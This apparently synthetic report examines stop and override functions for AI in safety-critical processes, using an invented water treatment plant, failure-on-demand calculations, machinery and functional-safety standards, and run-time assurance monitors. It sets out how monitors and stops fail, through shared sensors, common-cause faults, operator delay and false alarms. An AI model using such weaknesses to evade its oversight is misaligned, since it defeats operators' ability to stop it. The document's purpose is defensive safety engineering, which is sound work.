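# Shutdown and operator override in safety-critical AI: what would justify trust

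## What it means to stop or override an AI system

Shutdown and operator override are the two ways a person takes control of a process back from an AI system. The process may be a power plant, an aircraft in cruise, a drug pump on a hospital ward or a trading desk. In each case, operators hear much the same assurance, that they can trust the machine because they can always switch it off or overrule it. That is a good reason for trust only if somebody notices the trouble in time, the command gets through, and whatever runs the process afterwards keeps it out of danger.

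Stopping an AI system means ending its influence on the process it acts on, even if the software keeps running. A trading program that has lost its connection to the exchange has stopped in this sense, though it may still be calculating prices. Overriding an AI system means replacing one of its decisions or actions with another while the system stays in use. The operator is the person who is responsible for the process at the time and has the authority to stop or override the system.

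With approval in advance, the system proposes an action but does not take it until a person agrees. If the operator falls asleep, nothing happens, whereas a system that relies on an override button would carry out every decision. Approval can still fail because people tend to follow automated recommendations even when they are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

Different people are often responsible for stopping an AI system and for overriding it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a hospital tool that flags bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who disagrees with one flag overrides the tool by changing the report for that patient. A clinical lead who sees a pattern of errors stops the tool by suspending it for the affected kinds of case, and reports the fault to the vendor. The radiologist can decide from one scan in a few minutes, but the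 clinical lead needs results from many patients, which may take weeks to arrive.

### An invented water treatment plant

A hypothetical water treatment plant, used here as a worked example, takes water from a river and supplies a town of 50,000 people. Once a minute, an AI system reads the sensors and sets the pump speed, the dose of chlorine and the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together so that filters can catch it. One operator sits in the control room, usually with other work to do. A simple backup controller without machine learning can run the pumps at a fixed speed and dose chemicals in proportion to the flow. Treated water spends about six hours in a covered tank before it reaches the town.

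Suppose the AI raises the chlorine dose to 8 milligrams per litre on a day when 2 would do. The operator can override the AI by typing in 2, which leaves it in control of the pumps and the coagulant. Or she can stop it by turning a switch that disconnects it from the equipment and puts the backup controller in charge. Whatever takes over after a stop, whether a controller or a person, is called the fallback. The AI keeps computing doses, but they no longer reach the equipment. If the plant instead required approval in advance, she would have to approve each new group of settings before it took effect, 1,440 times a day.

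### Control points and safe states

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two international standards bodies, defines more exact terms. A control point is a part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives a signal. A controller is an authorised human, or another external agent, that uses a control point. Engagement of control is the process in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement is the process of releasing them. These terms differ from everyday usage, since a pilot who "disengages the autopilot" is engaging control in the specification's sense.

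Taking over the control points does not by itself change the process. ISO/IEC note that a transfer of control is a handover and need not include any control action. An operator who takes over a chlorine pump, for example, still has to set the right dose.

Under the ISO/IEC specification, a controller can intervene only if the AI system meets two conditions. The system must represent its state well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A plant with a good switch but no trustworthy gauge fails the first condition. The specification calls a system out of control when it is in an unsafe state and can no longer receive or execute instructions. It lists broken communications, defects, exhausted resources and security problems as possible causes.

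A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state counts as unsafe, including uncertain ones. If an operator cannot tell whether the water in a tank is fit to drink, she has to treat it as unfit. Whether a stop is safe depends on the state of the whole process, not only the AI. If untreated water still flows to the town after the AI stops, the process is in an unsafe state.

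A system can also fail at its task without becoming unsafe. ISO/IEC give the example of a lending system that blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted a credit risk. A system can also be in an unsafe state while operating exactly as specified, so neither an error message nor its absence reliably shows when to stop it. The specification adds a difficulty specific to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Nobody can determine all of such a model's possible outputs beforehand, so states that the designers never identified can always exist. If the designers tested a stop only from the states they had listed, it may still have to work from one they had not.

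The specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and one that makes control possible. The stop mechanism therefore has its own wiring, software and faults. AI safety researchers often use "control" more broadly. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, uses the term for all monitoring of a system after its creation and all intervention to keep its behaviour as desired, of which stops and overrides are only the most drastic kind.

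### Six steps, and how each can fail

A demand is an occasion that calls for a stop. Meeting a demand takes six steps: someone or something detects the problem, decides to act, issues the command, cuts the AI's influence, brings the process to a safe state and, later, restarts the AI. Gaube and colleagues similarly divide the human side of oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and list what each requires.

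On their account, detection requires that the relevant information reach the overseer, and that the overseer notice it and read it correctly. The water plant could fail at the first step. Dirt on the chlorine sensor makes it read low, so the AI adds more chlorine, but the operator's screen shows a normal reading because it uses the same sensor as the AI. Testing a hand-drawn sample would help her detect the problem, but watching the screen more closely would not.

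A person who has seen the problem may still not act. Gaube and colleagues name authority, skill, willingness, understanding of the situation and coordination with others as conditions for intervening. Applying their framework to an AI hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. At the plant, the operator may doubt that the backup controller will do better, or remember the last time she stopped the AI unnecessarily and had to explain herself. The consequences of an unnecessary stop, called a spurious stop, make people slower to use the switch the next time.

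The command then has to reach the system, which it may not do if the screen has frozen or the network between the control room and the pumps is down. Machine builders have rules for this step. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*, guidance from a maker of motor drives, requires a stop to take priority over any start command. To guard against failure of the button itself, the robot in Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* stops if it detects a fault in its emergency stop input. Many office-style AI deployments have no comparable protection, and their stop commands travel over the same network and through the same software as everything else.

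Disconnecting an AI may not end its influence, because it may affect a process by more than one path. Suppose the plant's engineers had let the AI update the backup controller's chlorine setting every night to keep it current. When the operator turns the switch, the AI is disconnected, but the backup controller keeps dosing at 8 milligrams because that was the last setting the AI sent. Similarly, in a financial market, orders that a program placed before it was stopped may still be pending.

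Reaching a safe state takes time, and some effects cannot be reversed. ISO/IEC warn that designers should consider irreversible side effects carefully, particularly in material processing and manufacturing. They also say that after a failed change of state, the system may return to its original state and either try again or stay there. This is reasonable for most changes but offers little reassurance for a stop, because the original state is the one the operator wanted to leave.

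At the plant, the operator has to notice the overdose, decide what to do, turn the switch and close the tank's outlet before the bad water reaches the town. If the overdose begins at 2:00 a.m. and water moves through the tank in order, the first bad water reaches the town at 8:00. An operator who notices at 5:00 and takes half an hour to decide before turning the switch has two and a half hours left to close the outlet. If she notices at 8:30 and turns the switch at 9:00, the switch works just as well, but the town has already had an hour of overdosed water.

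Restarting a system can bring back the hazard that led to the stop. Kollmorgen requires that resetting a stop create no hazard, and Techman Robot tells users to confirm that no hazardous condition remains before they release the emergency button. At the plant, the sensor must be cleaned before the AI is restarted. If the morning shift switches the AI back on without cleaning it, the overdose will begin again while the operator believes the night shift dealt with the problem.

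### Why "off" is not always safe

People have had to stop industrial machines for much longer than AI systems, and machinery standards distinguish three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for robot arms, following IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The US standard, NFPA 79, distinguishes the same three kinds, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains.

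| Category | What happens | At the invented water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Someone opens the main breaker; pumps and dosing die together |
| 1 | The machine stops under power, then loses power | Pumps slow down over a minute, then switch off |
| 2 | The machine stops and keeps its power | Pumps stand still with their drives live, ready to resume |

A category 0 stop is the simplest and roughest. Each joint of the robot brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but the control system has to work properly until the arm stops. The robots therefore use category 0 when the fault is in the safety-related part of the control system. The water plant has the same trade-off. Cutting power to large pumps all at once can send a damaging pressure wave down the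 pipes, while slowing them gradually relies on electronics that may be faulty.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and it must override every other function in every operating mode. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, which restates the standard for buyers of the company's motors, bases the choice between the two categories on a risk assessment of the particular machine. One manufacturer's *Safety manual for robot* calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguarding, such as sensors that halt the robot when a person comes near. This is a worrying comparison for AI, where the override is often the main safeguard offered.

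A machine can still hold dangerous amounts of energy after its power is cut. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, warns in its technical manual that capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders can store this energy, and that a robot arm held up by hydraulic pressure can drop on a worker when the pressure is lost. Engineers can usually deal with this in a robot cell by adding brakes, and standing still is then a safe state.

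Some processes can't be brought to a safe stop right away. An airliner with its engines off in cruise can glide for perhaps twenty or thirty minutes while its pilots find somewhere to land. They can switch off the autopilot at any moment, but then they have to fly the aircraft themselves, because it isn't in a safe state until it is on the ground. A nuclear reactor is even harder to stop safely. Dropping the control rods ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products in the fuel keep releasing heat, about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and roughly half a per cent a day later. For a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, half a per cent is 15 megawatts of heat that still has to be removed. The water plant can pause until its tank runs out. After that, the pressure in the town's pipes falls, and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks.

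For processes like these, stopping the AI transfers control to a fallback, so the result can be no better than the fallback. The EU's AI Act calls for a way to bring high-risk systems to a halt in a safe state, which presupposes that such a state exists and that someone has worked out how to reach it.

### Should the human always have the last word?

The demand for overrides rests on a broader principle, that AI should support human decisions rather than override them. The best-known source of this principle in Europe is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an independent expert group presented in April 2019. The first of its seven requirements, "human agency and oversight", is that AI systems should help people make informed decisions and that people should oversee the systems through approaches called human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.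 In common usage, a human in the loop takes part in each decision, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human in command decides whether and how to use the system. A separate requirement, on robustness, includes a fallback plan.

The following month the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It is not legally binding, though the G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it. Since a revision in May 2024, Principle 1.4 has asked for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that an AI system can be overridden, repaired or safely decommissioned if it risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The principle doesn't specify who or what does the overriding, so an automatic cut-out would satisfy it. The OECD's background note on the revision mentions "human interaction", but the principle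 itself does not.

Principle 1.2 of the OECD text covers the human's role, listing a capacity for human agency and oversight among the safeguards for human rights and democratic values. The text therefore supports human control both because people are entitled to a say and because dangerous systems need an off-switch. These two separate grounds usually lead to the same conclusion, but not always.

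"Support rather than override" can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the operator prevails whenever operator and machine disagree. On the second, people set limits within which the machine may act without asking, or even refuse an instruction. Suppose a water plant's designers add a hard limit that blocks any chlorine dose above 5 milligrams per litre, whoever requests it. The limit violates the first reading because it overrules the operator, but on the second it is an example of human control, exercised calmly and in advance.

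Machine safety practice partly supports each reading. Anyone at the emergency button has the final say on stopping a robot, but a worker cannot order it to keep moving through a safety stop. This asymmetry works well where stopping is safe. It gives less guidance at the water plant, where stopping the chlorine can be as harmful as adding too much.

Operators should have the last word because they may know something the designers did not. If a sewage spill upstream calls for 7 milligrams, a hard limit below that becomes dangerous. The case for limits is that operators are slow, get tired and make mistakes. Gaube and colleagues point to evidence that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias, and warn of an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. The choice therefore depends largely on how often, in a given process,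 the operator has both better information than the people who set the limits and enough time to use it. Where that hardly ever happens, giving the operator the last word does little to protect anyone, though it does make clear who is to blame.

### Calibrated trust

Judging whether a stop or an override justifies trust requires a measure of justified trust. The usual one comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, and people can trust a system without relying on it or rely on it without trusting it. An operator may trust the AI but still run the plant by hand because switching over is a nuisance, or distrust it but leave it on because she has no time to do the job herself. How often operators stop or override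 the AI is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, leads to misuse, where people rely on automation even though its assumptions no longer hold. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. When trust falls short of the system's capabilities, the result is distrust, which leads to disuse. Lee and See's example is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

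Trust that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular task or moment. Lee and See also ask how precisely trust tracks differences in capability, which they call resolution, and whether it attaches to particular functions and moments, which they call specificity. The water plant's operator might have good reason to trust the AI with the pumps in all weather, but with the chlorine only when the river is clear. If she holds one general opinion of the AI, she will rely on it too much during a flood or too little in a dry summer.

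When an AI system has an override, the operator has to decide how far to trust both the AI and the override. Suppose she knows that the AI misjudges the chlorine dose several times a year, and tolerates this because she can always switch it off. She is right about the AI, but her reliance on the plant as a whole is still misplaced if switching the AI off leaves the backup controller with the AI's last setting, or if she usually discovers the error too late. To calibrate her trust, she would need to know how often the AI goes wrong and how often, when it does, the override works in time.

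## Calculating how reliable a shutdown function is

How much the water plant's operator can rely on her stop switch depends partly on how often it would fail when she needed it. Engineers in the chemical, oil and nuclear industries express this as the probability of failure on demand. A value of 0.01 means that the switch fails one time in a hundred when it is needed. The method works well for relays and valves but less well for people, and engineers still disagree about how to adapt it to AI.

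### Safety instrumented systems and integrity levels

Industrial plants usually separate their everyday automation from their safety automation. The basic process control system uses signals from the process and the operator to make the process behave as desired, according to a glossary from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. A safety instrumented system acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, and then brings the plant to a safe state. It consists of a sensor, a logic unit that determines whether to act, and a final element, such as a valve or a breaker, that carries out the action.

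At the water plant, the AI acts as the control system. The plant's safety instrumented system might be a second chlorine analyser, a small logic unit with a fixed limit, and a relay that disconnects the AI and puts the backup controller in charge. The second analyser is worth buying because the safety system is often needed due to a fault in the control system, like the dirty sensor that misled both the AI and the operator.

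The international standard IEC 61508 and its process industry counterpart, IEC 61511, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training slides from an industry group, gives the range for each level for functions that act only on demand. The instrument maker PR electronics also gives the ranges for functions in frequent or constant use, which engineers rate by failures per hour.

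| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 0.001 to 0.01 |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, translates SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years. That is the strict end of the SIL 4 range, which starts at one failure in about 11,000 years.

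### One channel

The failures that matter here are dangerous and undetected. For example, a relay contact can weld shut without anybody noticing until they test the relay or need it. If a relay instead fails open, it stops the plant and everybody notices. Engineers write the rate of dangerous undetected failures as λ.

Suppose a crew last tested the channel t hours ago. The probability that it has failed since is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as that number is small. The probability climbs from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, where T is the interval between tests. A demand may come at any point in the interval, so the relevant figure is the average:

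probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If the water plant's whole channel has a rate of 2 failures per million hours and is tested yearly (every 8,760 hours), the result is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.009, which is within SIL 2. Testing every three months lowers it to about 0.002. The assumed rate is plausible, since the 61508 Association's slides use 2.1 per million hours for a shutdown valve with its actuator and solenoid.

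The formula holds only for small failure rates and, as *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* points out, for perfect testing and repair. A yearly test at the plant might consist of turning the switch and checking that a panel light changes, which would miss a fault that lets the AI's signal through anyway. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the control-system maker Yokogawa, applies the formula twice, once to the failures the test can find, using the test interval, and once to the rest, using the equipment's lifetime. If the plant's test finds 85 per cent of failures and the equipment stays in place for 20 years, the probability of failure rises from 0.009 to 0.034. Quarterly testing would lower it only to 0.028, because failures that the test never finds account for 0.026. The plant would therefore gain more from improving the test than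 from repeating it more often.

The 61508 Association's worked example is a pressure protection system with three transmitters, duplicated electronics and two valves. The system reduces risk by a factor of about 717 with perfect tests and 295 with more realistic ones. A crew that strokes, times and inspects a valve but skips the leak test misses the 15 per cent of failures that are internal leaks. With perfect tests, the valves account for three quarters of the failure probability and the electronics for about a sixth of one per cent.

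### Two channels and the causes they share

An obvious improvement is to add a second analyser, logic unit and relay, wired so that either channel can disconnect the AI. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, note that independent channels do not fail at exactly the same moment. The danger is that the second fails before anyone discovers that the first has. The probability that both have failed t hours after a test is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval. For the water plant, that average is 0.0001, about 85 times lower than with one channel.

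Real channels are not independent, though. The same river mud can coat both analysers, or one technician can miscalibrate both on the same morning. Engineers call these common-cause failures and describe them with a factor β, the fraction of failures that take out both channels together. With β at 5 per cent, the sum for the plant is:

- independent failures: (0.95 × 0.0175)²/3, or about 0.00009;
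- common-cause failures: 0.05 × 0.00876, or about 0.00044.

The total is about 0.0005, which is within SIL 3. Common causes account for a twentieth of each channel's failures but more than four fifths of the chance that the pair fails. A third channel of the same kind would reduce the 0.00009 from independent failures but barely change the 0.00044 from common causes.

Five per cent may also be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest 12 per cent for shutdown valves (an industry handbook gave 5), 15 per cent for gas detectors (the handbook gave 7) and 20 per cent for fire dampers. Using 12 per cent in the water plant's calculation gives about 0.0011, which lowers the plant from SIL 3 to SIL 2. The installations differed a great deal, and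 some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so even the new averages may be quite wrong for a particular site.

Nuclear plants use about as much redundancy as is practical. According to the regulator, the NRC, a study of American reactors built by Combustion Engineering combined operating records from 1984 to 1998 with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace which combinations of failures defeat a system. Idaho National Laboratory put the average chance that the automatic shutdown system would fail at between 6.5 and 7.5 in a million. Common causes contributed about 99 per cent of that chance.

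One cheap defence is to test the channels at different times, which *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics* calls staggered testing. If the water plant tests one channel in January and the other in July, the independent part of the sum falls by more than a third. The common-cause part can fall by half, because the next test of either channel will reveal a failure that has killed both. This second reduction requires the crew to check the other channel on the same day they find one dead.

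### Putting a person in the chain

So far the stop has been automatic. But operators are usually told that *they* can stop the AI, which means a person has to respond to the problem before the relay operates. Suppose the operator fails to act in time on one demand in ten. That number is only an assumption; experiments have measured how people respond, and the results vary a lot by task.

The stop now needs both the operator and the hardware to work. With one channel and a yearly test, the chance that it fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.991, or about 0.11. With two channels it is 0.10, the same to two decimal places as with hardware that never failed.

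Multiplying by the number of demands gives an accident rate. At two demands a year, and assuming that every failed stop leads to an accident, the plant could expect the following:

| Hardware | Automatic stop: failure on demand | Automatic stop: one accident in | Operator must act: failure on demand | Operator must act: one accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.009 | 57 years | 0.108 | 4.6 years |
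| One channel, quarterly test | 0.002 | 230 years | 0.102 | 4.9 years |
| Two channels, yearly test, 5% common cause | 0.0005 | 940 years | 0.1005 | 5.0 years |

With the operator in the chain, no version of the plant reaches even SIL 1. The second channel makes the automatic stop 16 times more reliable but the operator's stop only 7 per cent more reliable, because most failures of the operator's stop come from the operator rather than the hardware. A vendor who responds to doubts about an override by describing the quality of the button has therefore not addressed the main source of failure.

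The multiplication somewhat overstates hardware failures, because the first failed stop would reveal the dead channel and the plant would presumably repair it before the next demand. This is why IEC 61508 rates a function by failures per hour once demands come more than once a year. The same reasoning does not apply to the operator, who can be late one month and again the next.

A person does much more good as a backup to an automatic stop than as a part of it. If the operator has a completely separate switch to use when the automatic stop fails, the failure probability drops from the single channel's 0.009 to 0.0009. Reactors have this kind of backup, but the gain is smaller. In two of the Combustion Engineering designs, Idaho National Laboratory found that counting on the operator's manual trip lowered the failure probability from 7.5 to 1.9 in a million, about a factor of four.

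The gain is limited because the manual and automatic routes share equipment. In the General Electric system that Idaho National Laboratory analysed, the manual signal had to pass through the same relays as the automatic one. For Westinghouse reactors, the laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* puts common-cause failures of the trip breakers at less than 10 per cent of the total without the operator and about 30 per cent with the operator. The share is higher with the operator because pressing a button can overcome some failures upstream of the breakers but cannot open a stuck breaker.

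### Proving the figure by trial

These calculations use failure rates from the service history of similar parts. A new design has no service history, so its makers may try to demonstrate its failure rate directly by triggering the shutdown repeatedly.

If a stop fails with probability p, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.001 if a stop with p = 0.001 would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. Solving 0.999^n = 0.05 gives n = 2,995, or about 3,000 trials without a failure. The same claim at 99 per cent confidence takes 4,603 trials. Claiming that p is below 0.0001, the threshold of SIL 4, takes about 30,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If one trial fails, the 0.001 claim at 95 per cent confidence takes roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure.

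At two real demands a year, it would take 1,500 years to reach 3,000 demands, compared with about eight years at one artificial test a day. Strictly, the result applies only to the software version that was tested, so a substantial change in year six might mean starting again.

The trials also have to resemble real demands. Pressing the button three thousand times in quiet conditions shows only that it works in quiet conditions. The usual calculation also treats the trials as independent, which is hard to defend when they share conditions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe how an assessor can build doubts about independence into the calculation and derive a more cautious bound. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical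 testing when engineers validate software at SIL 4, but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. The annex that lists the required numbers of failure-free demands is guidance, so compliance with it is optional.

Low reliability targets are easy to check for human operators. Twenty-nine unannounced drills without a failure would support the claim that operators miss fewer than one demand in ten. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in a thousand would take 3,000 drills without a failure, the same number of tests as for a machine, and it would probably be impossible to surprise a control room that often.

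### What AI does to the sums

The accident rates above depend on the stop getting two demands a year. With an old controller, the plant can count these demands in its logs. An AI controller may have no useful logs, and each retraining can change its behaviour. If a new version makes 20 dangerous mistakes a year instead of two, an operator who misses one demand in ten will have two accidents a year instead of one every five years, even though the switch is as reliable as before. A version that makes fewer dangerous mistakes would lower the accident rate.

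ISO and IEC addressed this problem in TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI by its role in safety, and one category covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it. The report's example is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the water plant's AI does.

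A second difficulty is that λ covers only failures caused by broken parts. The AI can dose 8 milligrams of chlorine with every part working, because nothing in its training covered that sort of river water. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure, which recurs whenever its cause is present until someone changes the design or the procedures. Ordinary software also fails this way, and the established remedy is to use stricter development methods for each higher integrity level. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that strict methods are not enough for machine learning, where the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns.

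This problem is most serious when a learned model is part of the shutdown function, for instance as the monitor meant to detect an overdose. Frequent testing reduces λT/2 because it catches worn parts sooner, but it doesn't prevent failures on an input that the model gets wrong every time.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system that has to recognise a sign in a series of camera images. The analysis treats each missed image as a random failure and combines the images by a vote. Suppose a detector misses one image in ten and the system needs to find the sign in three images out of five. The system overlooks about one sign in 117 if the misses are random, but one in ten if they are consistent, meaning that the detector misses every image of certain signs. The paper identifies consistent failure as the worst case. Which figure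 is closer to the truth depends on why the detector misses images, and that can't be determined from its average accuracy.

A confident output also does little to show that the system is right. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. It allows for statistical evaluation of AI, but notes that this produces a confidence interval on the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and that the interval is valid only if the test data are close enough to what the system meets in service. For example, test data from a dry year provide little evidence of how a plant's AI will perform in a flood.

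The third difficulty is that the monitor may share the AI's sensors or blind spots. Suppose that one in five of the plant's demands arises because dirt on a chlorine sensor gives the AI a false reading, and that the monitor reads the same sensor. The monitor will then miss all of those demands, so its probability of failure is at least 0.2, compared with 0.009 for the hardware, however often the crew tests the relay. Two neural networks trained on the same data may have a similar problem even with separate sensors, since both can fail in situations the data didn't cover. The β factors that Hauge and colleagues measured are for valves and detectors, so they can't be used to estimate this overlap. TR 5469 suggests reducing it by using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, and says designers who use an AI monitor should consider how independent it is of the AI it watches.

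It is more promising to make the monitor so simple that it might have no faults at all. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to calculate the benefit. If a complex channel fails on one demand in a hundred, and engineers judge that a simple channel has a one in a hundred chance of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Multiplying two ordinary failure probabilities would be risky, since the same hard demand might defeat both channels. This calculation is valid because it uses the chance that the simple channel has any fault, and a channel without faults would handle even the hard demands. Similar reasoning supports run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor takes control from a complex controller before it crosses a limit. The calculation does not make a monitor reliable if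 its sensor is dirty or its designers chose the wrong limit.

### The price of stopping too often

Making the stop more sensitive also makes spurious stops more likely, because a second channel that can stop the plant can also stop it when nothing is wrong. In the 61508 Association's data, a valve assembly fails in the safe direction 3.9 times per million hours. If every such failure shut a line, one valve would cause a spurious stop about every 29 years, and two valves about every 15.

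Voting is the usual compromise. In the association's example, the system has three pressure transmitters and trips when two agree, so one faulty transmitter can neither stop the plant nor prevent a stop. This arrangement is somewhat more likely to miss a real demand than one with two transmitters where either can trip the system.

With an AI monitor, false alarms can be far more common than broken valves. The water plant's AI makes a decision every minute, or 525,600 a year. Even a monitor that wrongly flags only one decision in 10,000 would stop the AI about 53 times a year. With two real demands a year, about 26 of every 27 alarms would be false.

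Each of those stops hands the plant to the backup controller, and handovers carry some risk. If one unnecessary handover in a thousand leads to an accident, the false alarms cause 0.053 accidents a year, three times the 0.0175 that the single automatic channel would cause by failing to stop. If the alarms go to the operator, she will probably start to doubt them. If she then misses two real demands in ten instead of one, the accident rate doubles.

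The plant could require three alarms in a row before it stops the AI. This delays the shutdown by two minutes, which is acceptable for a plant with six hours of water in its tank but not for an aircraft close to the ground. It also helps only if the false alarms are brief and unrelated; if cloudy water triggers a false alarm, it will do so three minutes in a row. The alternative is to set tight fixed limits on what the AI may do, but that can leave little reason to have the AI because, as TR 5469 observes, a learned controller under overly simple limits can end up behaving just like the limiter.

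### Standards for AI in safety functions

The current edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods and risks but, as a technical report, sets no binding requirements. It records that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some expressly forbade it.

Its central idea is to sort AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with the existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, the report identifies no methods that would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model on top of it is more likely Class II or III. The report's example scheme allows learning during operation only where the AI is separated well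 enough that it cannot affect the safety function. Under that scheme, the water plant's AI would have to finish learning before it went into service, because it can increase the demand rate.

The binding text is supposed to come from a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the scope of Part 1, on requirements. DIN also lists Part 2, on guidance, as a project. Both parts cover AI inside a safety function and ordinary safety functions, such as the water plant's, that guard an AI system. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains application examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

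IEC 61508 is under revision. The draft third edition, as set out in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, covers Class I software, and covers Class II only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, engineers can apply an integrity level to the hardware that runs the software. Under the draft, a person can be part of a safety system, but the draft does not cover the human side of the design in detail. This leaves a lot for others to address, because much of the failure probability can come from the operator. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, and the new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

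For now, an engineer who wants to use AI in a safety function has to make most of the case alone. Railways don't use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track because these tasks need high integrity levels, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Kindermann (2025), the head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, discussed such uses in a mailing list message, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He expected that anyone defending one today would have to explain why they took the risk, but thought people might one day have to explain why they had not used AI if it would have prevented an accident. His working group was about to discuss how much to demand of AI that reduces risk by less than SIL 1 requires. Some in the field would regulate such AI only lightly, but Kindermann wanted proper management of requirements and versions even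 there, along with solid proof that the concept works.

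## Engineering tests of stop and override functions

Engineers can test a relay by tripping it, but they have no comparable test for a neural network, which can behave well on a million inputs and badly on the next one. Those who want to use a network in a dangerous process therefore tend to test the equipment around it rather than try to prove the network itself safe. That equipment has to detect when the AI is leading the process toward an unsafe state, take control from it, and bring the process back within limits before harm occurs.

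### Run-time assurance

Aviation software developers normally trace every part of a program to a written requirement and show that their tests run all of the code. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from an avionics maker, explains that these checks do not work for a learned component because nothing in its source code corresponds to a requirement, and running every line shows little about what the component will do. The company instead applied ASTM F3269, a standard practice for keeping unmanned aircraft within safe limits when they contain complex functions. Under this approach, the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and engineers rely on monitors and a safe alternative to prevent harm.

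The classic design is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the process, a simple trusted controller stands by as a backup, and a monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update controllers during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup need not do the complex controller's job. At the invented water plant, the backup has to keep chlorine and pressure in a safe range but does not have to save electricity. The complex controller can also be a human pilot, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), as in the fighter-jet system that automatically pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground.

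The hard part is the switching rule. A monitor that waits until a drone has left its safe region is useless, because a drone in motion cannot stop at once. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, use a rule that works as follows:

1. The engineers define a safe region, such as all positions where the drone touches no obstacle.
2. At fixed intervals, the monitor works out every state the drone could reach within the next two intervals, whatever the complex controller commands.
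3. If any of those states lies outside the safe region, the backup takes over.
4. The backup keeps control until the drone is far enough inside the region that no command could take it out within two intervals. The complex controller then takes over again.

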